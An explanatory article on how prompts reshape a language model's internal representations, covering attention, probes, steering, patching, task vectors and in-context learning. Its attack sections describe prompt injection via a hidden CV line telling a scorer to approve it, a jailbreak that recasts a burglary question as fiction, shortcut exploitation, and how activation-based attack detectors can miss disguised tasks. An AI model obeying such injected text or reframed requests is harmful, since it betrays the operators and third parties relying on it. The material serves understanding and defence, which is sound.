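# How Prompts Reshape a Language Model's Internal Representations, and How Adversaries Use This

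## What happens inside a language model when it reads a prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The input text is called the *prompt*. In a modern product, it contains the user's question along with standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, web pages, files, and the output of any programs the model has called.

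A sentence of plain English in a prompt can turn the same language model into a translator or a customer service agent. The instruction reaches the model as text among other text, and it affects the output only by changing the numbers that the model computes on the way to its next word. These numbers come in lists, or vectors, which researchers call *representations* or *activations*. Although people often compare prompting to programming, a computer executes a line of code according to fixed rules. The difference matters for security because anyone who can get text into the prompt, including an attacker, can change the model's representations.

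### From tokens to a next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Software first splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "By the river, the bank" has six tokens, including the comma. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and uses that row as the token's starting vector. "Bank" has the same starting vector in every prompt. The vector may have a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

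The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96), and each layer does two things to them.

The first is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. An attention layer has many *heads* that work in parallel. For every position, a head multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it scores each position so far by taking the dot product of that position's key with the query at "bank". The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "bank". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from one token to another,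 and points out that separate matrices determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

In GPT-type models, attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. The vectors for a company's instructions at the top of a prompt are therefore the same whatever document follows. The document affects the vectors from its first token onward, including the last one, which the model uses to begin its answer.

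The second step is the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this network as a memory of keys and values. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a stored pattern, the key. The better the match, the more of a second stored vector, the value, the neuron adds. Much of what the model learned in training, including facts, seems to enter here. The division of labour between attention and feed-forward blocks is not strict, though. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention primarily routes and combines information, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

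Both steps add to the vector they started from and leave the old content in place:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), components communicate across layers and positions only through this stream, which explains why so many researchers measure it. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

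What remains is to turn the final vector at the last position into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

Here h_L is that final vector, LN is a normalisation that rescales it, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every token gets a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the procedure.

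The matrices described here are all *weights*, which are set during training and don't change when the model reads a prompt. A prompt changes only the activations. These include the attention weights, despite their name, because the model computes them afresh each time. The weights stay fixed even during *in-context learning*, when a model appears to learn something from a prompt, such as a made-up labelling scheme from three examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the term should cover any context that improves later predictions, including instructions and role play as well as worked examples. Once the text is no longer in the prompt, the model loses whatever it "learned" from it. A developer may later retrain the model on stored conversations, but that is a separate process with separate risks.

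### The word "bank" in two prompts

The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy model without normalisation, where each vector has only two numbers, the first for landscape and the second for money. "River" is (3, 0), "loan" is (0, 3), and the ambiguous "bank" is (1, 1). The two prompts are "By the river, the bank" and "For the loan, the bank".

Suppose the toy model has one attention head, whose value and output matrices pass vectors through unchanged. At "bank", the head gives "river" a weight of 0.6, "bank" 0.4 and the other tokens almost nothing. Its output is then 0.6 × (3, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (2.2, 0.4). Adding this to the original (1, 1) moves "bank" to (3.2, 1.4). If "loan" replaces "river" and the attention weights stay the same, "bank" moves to (1.4, 3.2).

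The vector then passes through two feed-forward neurons. The first subtracts the money number from the landscape number and, if the result is positive, adds it to the landscape number. The second does the reverse for money. After "river", the first neuron computes 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8 and brings the vector to (5.0, 1.4), while the second gets a negative result and adds nothing. After "loan", the second neuron increases the money number and the first adds nothing.

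Finally, let the vocabulary offer only two continuations, "flooded", whose score is the first number, and "charged", whose score is the second.

| Stage | "By the river, the bank" | "For the loan, the bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "bank" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After attention | (3.2, 1.4) | (1.4, 3.2) |
| After feed-forward | (5.0, 1.4) | (1.4, 5.0) |
| Probability of "flooded" | 97% | 3% |
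| Probability of "charged" | 3% | 97% |

Predicting directly from the embedding would have given each of the two continuations a probability of 50%. Attention alone would have raised the more likely one to 86%, and the learned association in the feed-forward step produced the remaining increase. The weights are the same in both columns.

The toy model took "bank" as a riverside in the first prompt because attention mixed in the vector for "river", even though the prompt contained no instruction to read the word that way. An explicit instruction, such as a request to answer in French, can affect the output only by the same route. Attention copies the vectors of its tokens into later positions, where feed-forward layers respond to the mixture.

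### Concepts as directions

Unlike the axes in the toy example, those of a real residual stream have no labels. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along a single axis. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, which may have components along all the axes. The projection of an activation onto that direction (a dot product) then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. The idea is older than transformers. In early word vectors, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a point close to "Paris", as though the subtraction had isolated a direction for "capital of".

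The strong form of the hypothesis says that every activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak form claims only that some concepts are represented as directions. Barez and colleagues side with the weak form and call the hypothesis a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Models probably represent many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions can be only roughly perpendicular to one another, and moving an activation along one direction will also move it slightly along others.

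To find the direction that represents a concept, researchers compare a model's activations on two sets of prompts that differ in that concept. They can subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other, or train a classifier to tell the sets apart and use the direction along which it separates them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* to find a direction for factuality. They asked a model yes/no questions with known answers, recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was true. As the title suggests, a direction fitted in one context may not represent the same concept in another.

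### Probes, steering and patching

This kind of classifier is called a *probe*. It is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the activations. In the toy example, a probe that subtracts the second number from the first after the attention step gets 1.8 for the riverside and −1.8 for the lender, so it separates the two senses perfectly.

A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Suppose each toy vector had a third number that recorded whether the prompt contained a comma, and no later step used this number. A probe could read it without error, even though it had no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where high probe accuracy alone doesn't show whether the representation plays any part in the model's decisions.

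Probes can mislead in other ways. A probe may score well by memorising which labels go with which words. To check for this, researchers run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign random labels to word types and measure how well the probe predicts them. A complex probe may itself compute the property from fragments of other information. A probe may also fail to find a property that is present, because the model encodes it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

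*Steering* changes the activations. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. Adding (−1.8, 1.8) to the toy's "bank" after attention turns (3.2, 1.4) into (1.4, 3.2), and the rest of the model then runs as if the prompt had mentioned a loan. This is causal evidence, which a probe can't supply. But even if adding a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model may not rely on that direction without steering, and it may also represent the concept elsewhere. Barez and colleagues raise this caution about directions that switch a model's refusals on and off.

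*Patching* replaces a vector with one saved from a real run. The researcher runs both prompts, saves the vector for "bank" from the loan run, puts it at the same position and layer in the river run, and lets the remaining layers recompute. If the prediction flips from "flooded" to "charged", the vector at that position and layer carried the difference between the prompts. Because a vector carries many things at once, researchers sometimes swap only its component along one direction.

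The result applies only to the layer, position and pair of prompts that the researcher chose. A null result is also hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues describe *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for the change, so a part of the model that normally matters can seem to have no effect.

It is sensible to use a probe first to find where a property might be represented, then test that location by steering or patching, as Barez and colleagues recommend. For some purposes, the probe is enough. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when activations resemble those of a known attack needs a readable signal, but it can work whether or not the model depends on that signal.

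### One sequence for every source of text

Unlike the toy prompts, which had a single author, a working assistant's prompt combines text from several authors, and the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the "harmony" format for its gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence starts with a system message containing the model's identity and the date, followed by a developer message with a request for a friendly tone and a list of available functions. The user's question comes next, followed by the model's own reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees.

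*Role tags* separate the parts of a prompt. They are special tokens that open and close each message, with a short header naming its source as system, developer, user, assistant or a tool. Each special token is an entry in the model's vocabulary. The marker that begins a message is number 200006, and it gets its vector from the embedding matrix like any other token. A tag has an effect because later positions can draw on that vector. But an attention head can still copy from a tool's reply as freely as from a system message. OpenAI gives an order of precedence for conflicting instructions, from system down to tool, but the model has to apply it through its learned weights because no rule in the forward pass enforces it.

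*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) defines a token's role by the tags that enclose it, so the role can be read directly from the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model's internal representations reflect that role.

### Attacks, shortcuts and controls

*Prompt injection* happens when a model treats untrusted text in its prompt as authoritative and behaves differently as a result. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model does so. The candidate never had access to the system and only wrote a document that it would later process. According to David C, the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and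 only predicts the next token from everything before it.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house and is refused, then recasts the question as a scene for a novel and gets working advice. The person typing a jailbreak is usually the attacker, whereas in an injection the person typing is often the victim. The two can overlap, since an injected document may itself contain a jailbreak.

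Both kinds of attack can exploit *latent correlations*, associations that the model learned from data and relies on although no one stated them as rules. Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer messages, and the urgent ones in the training data were mostly in capital letters. The model may learn to treat capitals as a sign of urgency, and then anyone can get a message prioritized by writing it in capitals. Ordinary testing can miss this. Barez and colleagues warn that two models may give the same answers on every test message while one relies on a sound feature and the other on a brittle shortcut.

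A *code-level control* is a check that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a permission, a type check or a limit on which addresses an email tool may send to. For example, a developer can describe an output format in the prompt, such as a shopping list with a fixed structure, but OpenAI's guide warns that this only influences the model and doesn't guarantee the format. To guarantee it, the developer has to write a grammar and enforce it while the model generates. The software then rules out every token that would break the format, however probable the model made it. The description in the prompt works by shifting activations, and other text in the prompt can shift them back. The software applies the grammar after the model has computed its probabilities, so no text in the prompt can override it, but the grammar doesn't control which groceries end up on the list.

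## How does an instruction change the way the same content is represented?

In the toy model, swapping "river" for "loan" moved the vector for one word. A real instruction, such as a request to name the emotion in a text, has to work on whatever text follows it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied the effect of instructions in six models by keeping a large set of texts fixed, changing only the instruction, and comparing the resulting vectors. The largest part of the movement they measured was the same shift for every text. The instruction also brings texts with the same emotion closer together, which a common shift can't do.

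### The same stories under two questions

One of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's datasets has 1,920 short stories, which combine eight emotions with eight topics such as careers and travel. A model reads every story twice, once after a question about its topic and once after a question about its emotion. The researchers save the vector at the last token of the prompt at each layer. Every story then has two vectors per layer, and any difference between them comes from the question.

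Three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) received the stories, passages in six writing styles, and texts containing numbers. Three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) received pictures that evoke emotions, pictures in different artistic styles, and everyday photographs with people to count. Some pairs of questions were about two attributes of the same item, such as topic and emotion. Other pairs went from an open question to a yes/no question, or started with an irrelevant question, such as one about the capital of France.

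The effect of the question grows with depth. The squared distance between the two sets of vectors, divided by the squared magnitude of the first set, was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 near the top. In the top layers, items that shared the attribute the question asked about also formed tighter and better separated groups than they did under the other question.

### Five classes of map

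Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked whether one rule, the same for every item, could turn the vectors under question A into the vectors under question B. They tried five classes of rule, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

- A *translation* adds the same vector to every item.
- A *rigid map with uniform scaling* can also rotate or reflect the whole cloud of points and resize it by one factor.
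- *Axis-wise scaling* gives each axis its own factor after the rotation.
- An *affine map* allows any linear mixing, so each new coordinate can draw on all the old ones.
- A *nonlinear map* can also bend the space. They used a small neural network with one hidden layer.

Within each class, they looked for the map f with the smallest total squared error:

error = sum over items of ‖h_B − f(h_A)‖²

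Here h_A and h_B are an item's vectors under the two questions. They fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every item had served as a test item. If RSS_0 is the error from leaving the vectors where they were, and RSS_k is the error after applying the map from class k, then the share of the change that the class explains is

R²_k = (RSS_0 − RSS_k) / RSS_0

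The *incremental R²* of a class is its R² minus the R² of the class before it. It can be negative because a more flexible map may fit the training items better but the test items worse.

### Four stories in two dimensions

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions and there were four stories. Each has a topic t, which is +1 for careers and −1 for travel, and an emotion e, which is +1 for joy and −1 for sadness. A story is at (2t, 0.5e) after the topic question and at (0.5t, 2e) after the emotion question. The joyful career story, for example, moves from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). The squared distance between these points is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, and the other three stories move equally far, so RSS_0 is 4 × 4.5 = 18.

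Translation explains none of this, because the centre of the four points is (0, 0) both times and the best shift is therefore zero.

Rotation does not help. The stories form a wide rectangle under the first question and a tall one under the second. A quarter turn would lay one rectangle exactly over the other, but it would put every story on a neighbour's corner, and the error compares each story with its own target. The best rigid map therefore uses no rotation and shrinks everything by a factor of 8/17 (about 0.47), which leaves an error of 13.2 and explains 0.26 of the change. Axis-wise scaling explains all of the change by multiplying the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by 4.

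That works only because topic and emotion lie along the axes, which they generally don't in a real residual stream. If we turn both rectangles by 45 degrees, topic and emotion lie on the diagonals, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte's procedure gains nothing more from axis-wise scaling than from uniform scaling. The correct map now makes each new coordinate 2.125 times its old value plus 1.875 times the other coordinate's old value, and only an affine map can mix coordinates like this.

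| Most flexible map allowed | R², original axes | R², turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 0 |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Axis-wise scaling | 1 | 0.26 |
| Affine | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 1 |

The four stories also show why a high R² can mislead. After the topic question, two stories that differ only in topic are 4 apart, and two that differ only in emotion are 1 apart. After the emotion question, these distances are swapped. Shifting, rotating or resizing the whole cloud keeps the ratio of topic distance to emotion distance at 4 to 1, so none of these changes can regroup the stories by emotion.

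If the emotion question also moved every story 10 units to the right, RSS_0 would rise from 18 to 418. Translation would explain 400 of the 418, or 96%, and the entire regrouping would be in the other 4%.

### Explained variance and recovered behaviour

The real models resemble this last version. On average across models, datasets and layers, translation explained the most, affine maps added the next most, and rotation with uniform scaling came third. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear network added little. The proportions varied by model. Translation explained less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, the oldest of the three language models, than in those of Llama and Qwen.

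Cheng and Kriegeskorte used patching to find out which parts of the change matter for the output. They ran a model on a new item under question A, replaced the last token's vector at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model generate its answer. They used a keyword check to score whether the answer addressed question B and whether it was correct. They also patched in the item's actual vector from a run under question B. This second patch sets a ceiling on how well any fitted map can do, but it isn't the same as asking question B, because the rest of the prompt still contains question A.

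Translation alone changed many answers, and each further class of maps moved behaviour closer to the ceiling. However, translation and uniform scaling can't change how the items are grouped. Axis-wise scaling recovered part of the grouping under question B, and affine maps were the first to come close to it. The nonlinear network did slightly better still, but the step from axis-wise scaling to affine maps was larger. So although simpler maps account for much of the movement, much of the sorting by the attribute in question seems to come from mixing across dimensions.

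Some printed answers from LLaVA-OneVision illustrate the difference. Question A asked whether there were people in a photograph, and question B asked how many. Translation changed "yes" to a number but left "no" unchanged for two photographs without people. For another photograph, translation, rotation and axis-wise scaling all produced "two", while the affine map produced "10", as did the actual vector from question B.

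When question A was about the capital of France, the unpatched model answered "Paris" every time. Translation alone changed the answer to "two" for photograph after photograph, including one with nobody in it. With a rotation and a uniform scaling as well, the model answered "zero", "four" and "five" for photographs where it gave those answers with question B's own vector. The translation apparently conveyed the task of counting people but no information about the particular photograph. Rotation doesn't change the distances between the photographs' vectors, but it can turn the information about the photographs towards the directions that later layers read.

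Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether a map depends on the exact wording of the instruction. They fitted maps to three paraphrases of question B and tested them on vectors from the original wording. For Llama on the stories, the paraphrase maps did about as well as the original ones in all but the earliest layers. For LLaVA on artistic style, the paraphrase maps did so mainly in the deeper layers. The maps transferred less reliably to new content. When they fitted Llama's maps on the stories and applied them to the writing-style passages, translation explained much less of the change in deep layers, although transfer in the other direction worked better. A map fitted on one kind of content may therefore poorly describe the effect of the same instruction on another.

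### Task vectors and function vectors

Two 2023 papers introduced the idea that a prompt's task could be represented by a single vector. Both used prompts made of worked examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should complete with "Yellow".

Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that the model first compresses the examples in its prompt into a vector for the task, then applies that vector to the query. To separate the two steps, they replaced the query "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and patched in the saved vector at the arrow. That vector came from a prompt that did not contain "Corn".

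On 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or patching, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy. Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another. The vector mostly overrode the examples. When the examples were for giving the last item of a list and the vector was for giving the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

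Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts containing examples of one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest effect across tasks and called the sum of their average outputs a *function vector*.

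Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on queries without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began to define a word, it produced the word's opposite in 55% of cases with the antonym vector added, up from 1.5% without it.

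A function vector is a translation in the sense of the previous sections, because it adds the same vector whatever the query. Its success is consistent with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that a shift explains a large share of the change. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt and works like one representative example. If that is right, task vectors should work poorly on tasks that one example can't convey.

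### Where a fixed vector falls short

There is also a reason in the arithmetic of attention to expect trouble, set out by Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. Xiong and colleagues split an attention head's weighted sum, u, into the part from the examples, b, and the part from everything else. Let w be the share of attention that goes to everything else, and let u′ be the output the head would produce if it skipped the examples and scaled up its remaining weights to total one. Then

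u = w·u′ + b

The equation is exact for any head and any prompt because it only regroups the terms of the sum. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the examples, it adds what it copies from them and shrinks the rest of its output to 70%. A fixed vector can imitate the addition but not the shrinking, because the amount removed depends on the query.

Whether w and b stay roughly constant from one query to the next is an empirical matter. Xiong and colleagues found them stable enough to average over queries and reuse without the examples, and they called the result a *task operator*. They compared it with the older methods on four models. For Qwen3-8B, the accuracies in percent were:

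| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to capitals | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Translate | 0 | 69 | 49 | 37 | 67 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0 | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59 | 91 | 74 | 64 | 79 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 19 | 61 | 26 | 22 | 51 |

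A single vector is nearly enough for converting to capitals, but not for reversing a sequence, where the answer depends on every part of the input. The operator also acts on more tokens and layers than the vector does, so the comparison isn't only between adding and scaling. In Qwen3-4B, restricting the operator to the tokens of the fixed prompt template cut its accuracy on reversing from 39% to 8%. Much of the operator's advantage on that task therefore comes from acting on the query and answer tokens.

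### Do instructions and examples produce the same vector?

A user can ask for capital cities in words or show three countries with their capitals, and expect the same answer. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both prompts also produce the same internal vector. They adapted Todd's method to written instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with text that gave no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task. They then extracted function vectors for about 50 tasks in small Llama and OLMo models.

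Instructions did yield working vectors, which in the best models raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors from examples. When the 20 most influential heads for instructions were compared with the 20 for examples, seven heads appeared in both lists in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random selections of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but larger than chance.

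Adding both the example vector and the instruction vector generally worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so this is weak evidence that the two carry different information. Stronger evidence is that example vectors worked well in base models, which are trained only to predict text, while instruction vectors usually worked much better after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo, the gains came from training both on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers.

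Even among prompts that use examples, the format affects the function vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented the same relation, such as "opposite of", through open-ended examples in English or French and through multiple-choice questions. The open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced nearly perpendicular function vectors for the same relation. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors were robust to template changes, but they mostly changed prefixes and separators, which is a much milder test.

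Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They found such heads in similar layers and called the sum of their outputs a *concept vector*. The top five concept-vector heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads in any of the four models, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

The two kinds of vector had different effects on a prompt that contained three pairs of opposites, then two English–French translations, then the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured French and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The antonym function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised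 that of an opening bracket. The concept vectors from the same three sources raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. In general, though, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. The models represent "opposite" fairly abstractly, but the heads that contribute most to the answer also encode the format.

This makes it harder for a defender to detect from activations what a model is about to do. A detector fitted to written instructions might miss the same task when an attacker conveys it through examples. Davidson and colleagues expect disguised tasks to cause such difficulties, although they didn't test any attacks.

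### Straighter paths through activation space

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the path that activations take from one token to the next, whereas the studies above looked for a task in one vector or a set of heads. If the path is straight, extending it gives a good guess at the next activation, which might help the model predict the next token.

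To measure this, they took the step from each token's vector to the next and computed the angle between successive steps. An angle of zero means that the path goes straight on, and 90 degrees means a right-angled turn. They averaged the angles over a sequence and defined

straightening at a layer = average angle at the first layer − average angle at that layer

In Gemma-2-27B, a base model from Google, the path of the representations through a passage of natural text became straighter up to the middle layers and then curved again towards the output. Shuffling the words greatly reduced this effect. The path also straightened when the input was a random walk over a hidden grid of words, which required the model to infer which words were neighbours. With more of the walk in context, the path was straighter and the model gave higher scores to valid next words. Across five context lengths, the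 correlation between average straightening and these scores was 0.99.

Hosseini and colleagues then gave the model question-and-answer examples, such as countries and their capitals, and measured the straightness of each part separately. The fixed text between question and answer became straighter with every example. The question became less straight after the first example, and the answer showed no significant change, even though they analysed only cases the model answered correctly. With riddles, the answer was less straight after eight examples than with none.

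Straightening did not appear in the answers, which is evidence against it being the general way that models learn from a prompt. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model has several strategies and that the structure of the prompt determines which one it uses. The results are weaker evidence for this conclusion, because a single mechanism could produce different measurements in a long walk and in an answer of one or two tokens. Hosseini and colleagues also did not alter the straightness of a path to see whether predictions changed, so straightness could be a by-product of good prediction.

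### What the last token leaves out

Cheng and Kriegeskorte, like Hendel and colleagues, read and patched one layer at the last token of the prompt. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) also looked at the other tokens. They had base models classify sentences by sentiment, and measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories, both at the last token and in the average over the sentence's own tokens. Examples in the prompt made the categories easier to separate in the sentence tokens, in the early and middle layers. A written instruction hardly affected the sentence tokens and acted mainly at the last token. Both had an effect at the last token, so a study of that token alone would have missed this difference.

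They also found that well-separated categories don't guarantee good answers. With five examples, accuracy ranged from under 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they chose, while separability at the last token barely changed. The last token's vector contained the information needed to answer, but the model often failed to use it when converting the vector into a word.

The choice of token matters just as much for longer prompts. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:". A probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens. But when they patched the representations of these tokens into a prompt without examples, only the colon just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task.

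Even at that colon, the vector didn't always represent the whole task. When each answer required several different operations, the vector covered only the first, and the model formed representations of the later ones at the commas between the parts of its answer. For two counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be represented across several tokens or layers, so patching a single vector can't capture them. They advise against assuming that a model holds one stable representation of its task throughout a prompt.

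Most of these experiments used small models, partly because researchers need access to the weights to read or change activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte, Davidson and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues tested no models larger than about 8 billion parameters. Function vectors have worked at 70 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether the balance between shifts and affine mixing is similar in the far more capable models that companies now sell. The prompts were also simple, usually with one task, a short input and a short answer. None combined a company's instructions, a user's request and a retrieved document with different instructions.

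## Can a prompt change what words mean and what counts as true?

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. For example, it may define "strawberry" as the name of a new product, or contain a long conversation in which the assistant has claimed to be a god. Researchers have found that such prompts move the model's vectors for those words and claims, sometimes far enough to reverse a probe's output. It is harder to establish whether the model uses the changed vectors, and whether a reversed probe output means that anything like a belief has changed.

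### Familiar words on an invented map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), gave Llama-3.1-8B new relations between familiar words. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they repeatedly moved to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and wrote down each word they reached. This list was the whole prompt, with no mention of a grid. In other experiments, they arranged the words in a ring, and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

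The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. Park and colleagues scored it by adding up the probabilities it gave to all of that word's neighbours. For instance, if the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", the score after "car" is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird".

To see how the model arranged the words internally, they averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences. They then plotted the averages along their first two *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With a long enough prompt, the plot showed the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

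For a numerical measure, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbours in the graph have similar vectors:

E = sum over i and j of A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose "apple", "car", "bird" and "water" form a ring in that order, with "water" next to "apple", and their vectors are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the order around the square is apple, bird, car, water, then two pairs of neighbours in the ring are at opposite corners, with a squared distance of 2 between them. Swapping "bird" and "car" puts all neighbours in the ring at adjacent corners.

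| Neighbours in the ring | Squared distance, misplaced | Squared distance, adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| apple, car | 2 | 1 |
| car, bird | 1 | 1 |
| bird, water | 2 | 1 |
| water, apple | 1 | 1 |
| Energy (twice the sum) | 12 | 8 |

The raw energy falls whenever the points move closer together, even if their arrangement is no better. Halving the sides of the square divides the energy by four, so the misplaced arrangement would drop from 12 to 3, and putting all four words on the same point would give zero. One remedy is to divide by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. That sum is 16 for the original square, so the misplaced arrangement scores 0.75 and the other 0.5, and resizing the square doesn't change these scores. Park and colleagues instead standardised the vectors as a check and got similar, though noisier, results.

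In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. In a small causal test, they changed only the first two principal components of the last word's vector, to match those of another word in the graph. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 57% and 17%.

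### Weekdays in the wrong order

The 16 words had no obvious relation to one another, so the prompt had few existing associations to override. By contrast, language models already represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days around a new ring and gave the model pairs of days that were neighbours in the new order.

The first two principal components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The prompt had added a second arrangement without removing the trained one, which still accounted for more of the variation between the vectors. But with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new ring. The size of a pattern in activation space is a poor guide to its effect on the output, as it was with instructions, where a small part of the movement produced much of the sorting.

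### Is the map a mechanism or a by-product?

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the words can come to form a grid even if the model never uses the grid to find an answer. An *induction circuit* combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the current position. An induction head then finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves the token that followed. If "apple bird" appeared earlier in the prompt, the circuit raises the probability of "bird" the next time "apple" comes up. Successive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so copying gives valid answers without a representation of the grid.

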